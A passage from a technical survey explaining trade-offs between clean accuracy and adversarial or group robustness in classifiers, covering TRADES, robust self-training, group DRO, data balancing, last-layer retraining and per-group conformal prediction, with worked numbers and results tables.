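The 99% case shows where the bound comes from. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. To keep its total error rate at 1%, a classifier can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so in at least four fifths of them it must follow the weak features and overrule the strong one. The adversary can make the other 95% of cases look the same, by reversing the weak features while the strong feature stays right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and this time it is wrong. That leaves at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% correct answers. (The classifier could also spend some of its permitted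 errors on cases where all the features agree, but this would only lower the total.)

In general, let u be the classifier's error rate when all the features point to the right label, and v its error rate when only the strong feature is wrong. Clean error is pu + (1 − p)v. After the adversary reverses the weak features, each input looks like a genuine input with the opposite label, so the classifier is right exactly when it would be wrong on the genuine one. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least ½, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

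A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both clean and adversarial accuracy, which is exactly what the bound allows. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and slightly larger η, standard training gives more than 99% clean and less than 1% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. Unlike the spurious backgrounds behind the cows and camels, the weak features keep predicting the label on new data unless someone deliberately changes them.

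Some of the same behaviour appears with real images. The team trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a more robust classifier, and adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

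### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another. Adversarial error is the sum of the two. One CIFAR-10 model had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% adversarial accuracy, so its clean error was 15.1%, its boundary error 28.3% and its adversarial error 43.4%.

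The equation doesn't by itself imply a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which they can't both be zero. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. The perfect classifier has no clean error, but every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary, and its clean and adversarial errors are both 50%. In this example, though, a permitted change can move a point to where the correct label is different, so keeping the original label would usually be a mistake.

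Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term. It minimises the average of

loss(f(x), y) + β × the largest loss(f(x), f(x′)) over permitted changes

where f(x) is the model's output on the original input, x′ is the altered input, and β sets how much robustness counts. (The paper writes β as 1/λ.) The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards giving the same answer before and after the change.

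| Weight β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Handwritten digits, clean | Handwritten digits, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points. On the digits, it lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point, possibly because the task is easier. A developer can also adjust the balance without TRADES. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs when the researchers changed the size limit used in training.

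### Are the classes too close together?

In both artificial tasks, a permitted change can make an input from one class look like a genuine input from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this happens with real images. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class, measuring the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value.

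| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.1 |

After the team set aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, all these distances were more than 2ε. By a simple theorem, if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect adversarial accuracy for changes smaller than r.

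That classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible genuine input. If someone alters a genuine cat image by less than r, the result is within r of a genuine cat image but more than r from every genuine dog image, because those are all at least 2r from the original. The classifier therefore still labels the altered image "cat".

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. The theorem is sound, but it requires the classes to be separated over all possible images, not just in a sample. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't establish this.

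The measured distances show that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these particular images, but they can't rule out an unavoidable trade-off on new ones. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the artificial task with 10,000 weak features. Any two examples would differ a lot in at least one of those features, so the closest pair from different classes would be about 4 apart. The theorem requires a distance of only 0.12 for changes of 0.06, so this sample would easily meet that requirement. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new examples from that task.

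The experiments are better evidence that learning is a large part of the problem. An adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its CIFAR-10 training images, but much less so on new ones. It classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 93% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%.

Ordinary remedies for this problem help somewhat. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which discourages memorising. On the house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the best clean accuracy with standard training, 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by less than a point, to 86.4%, more than 7 points below that of standard training.

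### A cost of too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robust training can harm accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues assume that the correct answer is an exact linear function of the inputs and that permitted changes to the inputs never alter it. With unlimited data there would be no trade-off, but many models can fit a small dataset perfectly, and the training method determines which one is learned.

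A version of the three-feature example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Training picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, 1). The weight on x₁ is wrong, but the weight on x₂ happens to be correct.

A second, correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1, represents the extra information that altered copies provide. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the variance of x₂ in new data is more than three times that of x₁, adding this correct example makes the model's predictions worse on average. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit and the problem would disappear.

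On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. This fits their account, but in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and fell behind standard training as data increased. Both findings could be true over different ranges of dataset size. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical study by Min and others in which, if the adversarial changes are small enough, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

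If the problem is too little data, unlabelled images might help, since they are much easier to collect. The method that Raghunathan and colleagues studied, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

The standard model's labels keep the robust model close to it on ordinary inputs. For the linear case with unlimited unlabelled data, the team proved that the robust model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's, and that its adversarial error equals its clean error. With 500,000 unlabelled images, the results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 were:

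| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, labelled images only | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, labelled images only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without the unlabelled images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, it still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points relative to a standard model trained with the same extra images.

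The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of adversarial change. When attacks could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them slightly, robust training with labelled images alone raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Which assumption each side changes

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they describe different situations:

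| Argument | Can a permitted change make one class look like another? | How much data? | Does a classifier exist that is both accurate and robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Yes | Unlimited | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, strips | Yes, and it changes the correct label | Unlimited | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | The classes are fully known | Yes |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | No | Limited | Yes, but training may not find it |

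Researchers disagree about which row real images belong to. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people prove an accurate and robust classifier exists, since researchers keep adversarial changes too small for people to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of accuracy could depend on those features, and a model that didn't use them would lose those points however much data it had.

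Both effects could occur at once. The drop from training to test accuracy and the benefit of unlabelled images suggest that limited data causes much of the lost accuracy, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also stresses the importance of the amount of training data. There is less evidence on how much accuracy would still be lost with unlimited data. People's own performance shows that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but not that it can be robust and 99% accurate.

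### How large the cost has been

Papers on robust models usually report clean and adversarial accuracy, but not what a standard model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarial robustness. The table gives averages over the models in each category, with losses in clean accuracy measured in points.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Cost against the best standard model | Cost against the same or a similar architecture | Cost, exact matches only |
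|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10. The second row loses the least accuracy, probably because its limit on changes is stricter. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by only about 2.3/255.

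The architecture comparison better estimates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best standard models often have newer designs or more training data. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for one large network, WideResNet-70-16, and used that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the large network would have scored higher with standard training, this substitution understates the reduction. On CIFAR-100, the exact matches show a smaller reduction than the full set, but there are only ten of them. Even exactly matched models may have been trained with different recipes.

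Some of the paper's figure captions also conflict with its tables. One caption puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, which is impossible if the average is 87.5%. The numbers above come from the tables, which agree with each other and with the text.

The models date from 2018 to 2024, and the averages include many that later models have surpassed. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection, from 2024, has 93.6% clean and 75.3% adversarial accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for the TRADES model from 2019. Both kinds of accuracy have risen over time, but a developer using a fixed method and dataset still has to choose between them.

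Work from 2026 has reduced the loss of accuracy slightly further. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that training images already close to the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. Using smaller changes for those images barely affected adversarial accuracy, and choosing them well improved clean accuracy. With a small network on CIFAR-10, their full method reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% adversarial accuracy, an average of 67.2%. The best of the 11 earlier methods they compared averaged 66.9%.

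Hou and Liu instead built a network that takes the expected size limit as an extra input, so that it can behave differently when no attack is likely. On CIFAR-10, it had 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy at 8/255, close to or better than separate models trained for each case. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, a larger version scored only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a model trained for that limit. A system also needs some idea of how strongly someone may have altered an image to benefit from this design.

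### Effects on weak groups

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy and robustness between classes or groups. Later work found that adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features, which harms the groups for which those features are misleading.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens in a simple case. Their data have a core feature that always matches the label, like an animal's shape, and a spurious feature that usually does, like the background. They vary how often the spurious feature matches the label and how far apart the two classes lie on each feature, relative to the noise. This separation determines how easy each feature is to use.

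To make the mathematics tractable, they trained a linear classifier on clean data, altered every training example to work against it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They then compared the two classifiers on unaltered test data with equal numbers from each group. The effect depended on the data and on the type of size limit:

| Situation | Effect on accuracy with equal group sizes |
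|---|---|
| Spurious feature is easier to use and agrees with the label almost always | Falls under both types of limit |
| Spurious feature agrees with the label only moderately often | Can rise with a limit on each feature |
| Core feature is easier to use, even if the spurious feature agrees almost always | Can rise with a limit on each feature |

As a rough calculation, suppose shape averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, and background averages +0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels. The adversary moves each feature 0.25, the most allowed, toward the other class. This removes an eighth of the difference between the classes in shape but half of the difference in background, so the second classifier relies more on shape. If background had the larger difference, the second classifier would rely more on background, and its accuracy on cows on sand would fall.

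For the same reason, a small change removes a larger share of the signal from a feature that matches the label less often. Suppose both features take values around +1 or −1, and the background matches the label in 70% of cases. The background then points towards the correct label by an average of only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A change of 0.1 removes 10% of the signal from shape and 25% from the background. If the background matched in 95% of cases, its average would be 0.9, and the change would remove about 11%, almost the same as for shape.

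Simulations with two artificial features agreed with the theory, both for the two-step procedure and for ordinary adversarial training. With a limit on the total change, a few settings showed gains, but Wang, Pan and Wang attributed these to noise because neighbouring settings didn't show them. They didn't test real images, where it is hard to measure how easy each feature is to use. Developers therefore can't yet use this theory to predict whether adversarial training will raise or lower clean accuracy on images of cows on sand. They have to compare each group's clean accuracy before and after the training.

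## Training for even performance across groups

Standard training minimises the average loss, so small groups have little influence on the model. Minimax training minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. If s_g is group g's share of the training data and L_g is the model's average loss on that group, then

standard training minimises s₁L₁ + … + s_K L_K

minimax training minimises the largest of L₁, …, L_K

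A minimax model, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, can at best match the lowest possible average loss on the training mix. If one model is best for every group, it has both the lowest average loss and the lowest maximum loss, so there is no trade-off. Otherwise, reducing the worst group's loss may increase the average loss.

In the cows and camels example, the background classifier is 95% accurate on average and 0% accurate on unusual backgrounds, while the shape classifier is 85% accurate on both. If a developer used the shape classifier for a random fraction q of photographs and the background classifier for the rest, average accuracy would be (95 − 10q)% and worst-group accuracy would be 85q%. Each point gained on the worst group would therefore lower average accuracy by about 0.12 points.

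This argument assumes that standard training finds the model with the lowest true average loss. With limited data it usually doesn't, so another method can sometimes improve both numbers.

### Group DRO

The best-known method of minimax training is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), as developed by Sagawa and colleagues. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases. The program gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

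1. Measure the model's current loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Here is an example for the four groups in Waterbirds, with made-up losses, equal starting weights and η = 0.1. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for 20 steps.

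| Group | Weight in standard training | Loss | Weight after 1 step | Weight after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.3 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0.8 | 25.3% | 17.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 1.5 | 27.1% | 71.5% |

In real training, the model would improve on waterbirds on land as their weight grew, and the weights would then shift towards other groups. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

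Group DRO has little to work with once a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large model weights (10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare:

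| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the usual settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it raised it by 17 points on Waterbirds. The paper nevertheless concludes that group DRO brings no improvement under these settings. Its advantage over standard training was much larger under the restrictions, because standard training then sacrifices accuracy on the small groups.

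Even with a strong penalty, accuracy for waterbirds on land was 15 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

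A simpler alternative gives every group the same fixed weight. The next table compares the methods after a wider search over training settings. MultiNLI is the sentence-implication dataset from the BERT experiments. Its groups depend on the correct answer and on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "never".

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Standard | Equal fixed weights | Group DRO |
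|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal weights come close to group DRO on the photographs but do worse than standard training on MultiNLI. Groups differ in how hard they are to fit, so equal weights don't necessarily lead to equal losses. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights produces the minimax model. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the minimax problem, though, and they may not exist for neural networks.

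### Groups that can't do much better

A group's loss can also be high because its cases are hard. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.60 for Group 1 and 0.10 for Group 2, and a model has losses of 0.62 and 0.40. Group DRO would put most of the weight on Group 1, where the loss can fall by at most 0.02, and little on Group 2, where it could fall by 0.30.

In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) instead minimise the largest excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. In the example, their method would concentrate on Group 2. They estimate the lowest achievable loss by training separate models on each group and testing them on held-out patients. Because this estimate is noisy, they lower it by a margin that is larger for smaller groups.

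They applied the method to medical data in which patients had undergone different combinations of tests, and it reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. Excess loss alone can't explain this result. Group DRO minimises worst-group loss directly, so no method can achieve a lower one with unlimited data and the same set of possible models. Much of the gain may come from another part of the design, which uses data from other groups to improve predictions for groups with little data.

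### Penalising variance between environments

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixes of the training groups, but a new site may be more extreme than any of those groups. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) presents a method that aims to prepare a model for such sites by extending the differences between the training groups, which the paper calls environments.

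In the main example, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digits are coloured red or green. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape is right at most 75% of the time in all three. A model that uses colour has a worst training error of 20%, compared with 25% for shape, so group DRO produces a model that uses colour. But colour's error rises from 10% to 20% between the two training environments, and another increase of the same size would bring it to 30%.

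The minimax version of risk extrapolation makes this step explicit. The risk R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and m is the number of environments. The method minimises

(1 − mλ) × largest risk + λ × sum of the risks

where λ is zero or negative. When λ = 0, this is group DRO. When λ = −1, using error rates as the risks, colour scores 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 and shape scores 3 × 25 − 50 = 25, so the method chooses shape.

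Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more effective. It minimises

β × variance of R₁, …, R_m + sum of the risks

Colour has a variance of 0.0025 and a sum of 0.30, while shape has a variance of zero and a sum of 0.50. Shape therefore has the lower objective value once β exceeds 80.

In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment. Group DRO did little better, at 88.9% and 22.3%. The variance penalty lowered training accuracy to 71.5% and raised test accuracy to 68.7%. However, the researchers note that some of their results on this task relied on settings tuned on the test environment. They also report results on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, where developers have to choose settings without seeing the test data. There, the variance penalty scored 52.1% on coloured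 digits and standard training scored 52.0%. On three collections of photographs, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

The penalty can also shrink the variance by making the model worse in its best environment. This helps if the extra accuracy there comes from a spurious feature such as colour. But if one environment has noisier labels, the penalty may worsen predictions in the others for no benefit. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their method did poorly on artificial tasks where the noise differed between environments.

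### Variance across examples is a different quantity

Duchi and Namkoong, in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, also penalise variance, but across individual training examples instead of groups. They start from a worst case. Someone may change the weights of the n training examples, as long as the new weights stay within a chi-squared distance of the old ones, which a parameter ρ sets. If the losses vary enough,

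worst-case average loss = average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the losses / n)

The proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the variance bound for hospital shares. The equation is exact unless the worst case would need a negative weight for some example, in which case the right side is an upper bound.

A developer could add the square-root term directly to the average loss, but the result can have many local minima even when the original loss has only one, making the best model hard to find. The worst-case loss on the left avoids this problem. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, minimising it improved performance on rare classes but slightly worsened performance on common ones.

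The variance of a model's loss across examples is a poor measure of its robustness across groups. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the variance is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it depends only on average accuracy. In the four-hospital example, the variance is 0.055 for Model A and 0.069 for Model B, so A looks steadier even though its accuracy varies far more between hospitals. Differences between hospitals make up only about 12% of A's variance across patients.

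Most training uses smoother losses that also depend on the model's confidence, so the penalty can still change what a model learns. But a developer who wants similar results across hospitals should compute the variance from the hospitals' average losses.

### Balancing the data

Balancing the training data is simpler than any of these methods. A developer can delete examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, or keep all the data and sample each group equally often. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a collection of online comments). They chose each method's training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then measured how much worse the results were when they chose by average accuracy instead.

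| Method | Group labels in training? | Mean worst-group accuracy over four datasets | Change if chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% | −15.6 points |
| Sample classes equally often | No | 76.2% | −13.1 points |
| Sample groups equally often | Yes | 78.4% | −17.2 points |
| Delete down to the smallest group | Yes | 78.8% | −10.4 points |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | −14.9 points |

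Group DRO leads because of its result on MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by more than 8 points. On the other three datasets, deletion averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Deletion was also about seven times faster because it leaves little data to train on. On Waterbirds, it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images.

The last column shows how much model selection matters. Group DRO drops to 65.6% when a developer chooses its settings by average accuracy, below the 73.5% for standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. A team with only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy is a good substitute in many cases when no group labels are available.

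The reported benefit of robust training also depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the standard model. Sagawa and colleagues' standard models scored 63.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and group DRO scored almost 28 points higher. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and their standard models reached 85.5%. Group DRO reached 87.1%, a gain of less than 2 points. On CelebA, the gain was 41 points in the first study and 7 in the second.

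Exact balance may not be necessary. Pan and colleagues analysed an idealised task with two equally informative features, one of them spurious. They calculated how training on different mixes of four groups would affect accuracy on a test set with equal groups. Training on equal groups gave 92.1%. Of the 117,649 mixes, a tenth gave 91.8% or more, including some far from balanced. If one group is expensive to recruit, a team could aim for one of these mixes instead.

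Their calculation assumes the best possible linear classifier for each mix, which would require unlimited data. It therefore leaves out memorisation, one of the main problems with small groups. Pan and colleagues also found unbalanced mixes that matched the balanced one when they trained on variants of Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can compute good features for recognising birds even if its predictions rely on the background. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its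 accuracy on the kind of bird it classified less accurately was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

This suggests that the last layer gives too much weight to the background features. The method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting, replaces only that layer:

1. Train a network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Remove the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute features for a separate set of images with equal numbers from each group.
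3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 ten times with different balanced subsets, and average the results.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Standard | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
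| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

These results are about as good as group DRO's, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO is 3 points better on the worst group. Retraining needs group labels only for the small balanced set and takes minutes even for a network trained on ImageNet.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The networks' features didn't contain enough information to tell cars from trucks reliably when the digit always matched the label, but they did when it matched in 99% of cases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst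 group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious features.

### Which problems the methods solve

In the broadest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. In the hardest setting, the methods had no group labels, so those that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. Standard training averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy across the datasets. Last-layer retraining did best, at 66.2%, and group DRO reached 64.5%. Several methods designed to help low-accuracy groups did worse than standard training.

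The averages hide large differences between datasets. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, and from 41.7% to 75.8% on a set of chest X-rays in which some labels are rare. On another set of X-rays, where the main problem is rare patient groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.1%.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for only one part of the network at a time. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, in points:

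| Problem in the training data | Balance for the last layer | Balance for the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature predicts the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some attributes are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If an attribute is rare in the training data, the network may not have learned good features for it, and a new last layer can't make up for that. Balancing can't help if the attribute is missing, because there are no examples to balance. In either case, the developer probably needs more varied data.

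Some of the gains come with a loss of precision. In one set of the benchmark's results, for a model that predicts deaths from clinical notes, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 18.7% to 72.6%. But average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 76.1%, and the lowest precision for any class fell from 63.1% to 25.7%. AUROC barely changed (85.3% and 85.0%), so the new model was no better at ranking patients by risk. It seems mainly to have predicted death more often, which a hospital could also achieve by lowering the original model's cut-off.

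For tabular data, changing the type of model may help more than changing the training objective. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared robust and fair training methods with models that combine many decision trees. The tree models did well on weak groups, even compared with methods designed for that purpose, and were less sensitive to their training settings.

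### How much average accuracy it costs

Group DRO has lowered average accuracy by between almost nothing and 15 points. The table compares each group DRO result with standard training from the same study. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the others come from one set of results by Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Average accuracy lost | Worst-group accuracy gained | Break-even change |
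|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.5 points | 27.7 points | 11% |
| CelebA | 2.0 points | 41.1 points | 5% |
| MultiNLI | 1.4 points | 11.3 points | 11% |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 9% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 1.3 points | 5.5 points | 19% |
| Deaths from clinical notes | 15.0 points | 53.9 points | 22% |

The last column gives a way to decide whether the price is worth paying. Suppose that a fraction of the usual cases give way to cases from the standard model's worst group. On Waterbirds, the group DRO model is 3.5 points behind on the usual cases and at least 27.7 points ahead on the new ones. The two models tie when the fraction is at most

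points lost / (points lost + points gained) = 3.5 / 31.2, or about 11%

If a developer expects a smaller change and counts all errors equally, the standard model is the better choice. If errors on the worst group do more harm, group DRO may be worth using even if the mix stays the same.

### Prediction sets with a threshold for each group

Reporting a model's uncertainty may also protect a weak group without retraining. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at a stated rate, such as 90%. It scores each possible label by how poorly the label fits the image. It then uses a separate set of labelled images to find the threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores fall below. For a new image, it returns every label that scores below the threshold.

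*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail badly for a small group. With a standard model on Waterbirds, the sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up only 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so overall coverage on those images would still be 90% if the other groups had 91%.

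Octadion and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group. An image's group depends on its unknown label, so for each possible label they used the threshold of the group the image would belong to if that label were correct. They compared five training methods in eight combinations of dataset and network. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds, where it averaged between 86% and 88%.

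Coverage can improve without the predictions getting better, because on a two-class task a set that contains both labels always covers the right one but gives the user no information. Training affects how often this happens. With separate thresholds, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than standard training in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. A clinic that can send uncertain cases to a doctor might therefore start with separate thresholds and use robust training to reduce the number of cases it sends.

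## Language models and agents: spread across wordings and repeated runs

Testers measure how much a language model's answers depend on wording by rewording the prompt (the text they give the model) while keeping the questions the same. To measure the effect of chance, they run the same prompt several times. Each wording or run is a condition with its own accuracy, so testers can calculate the max-min gap and the standard deviation as they did for hospitals.

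But accuracy can stay the same while the answers change. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a hundred correctly under one wording, and questions 21 to 100 under another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, a gap of zero, yet it answers only 60 questions correctly under both wordings. Testers therefore also need to compare results on each question across conditions.

### Prompt formats and answer scoring

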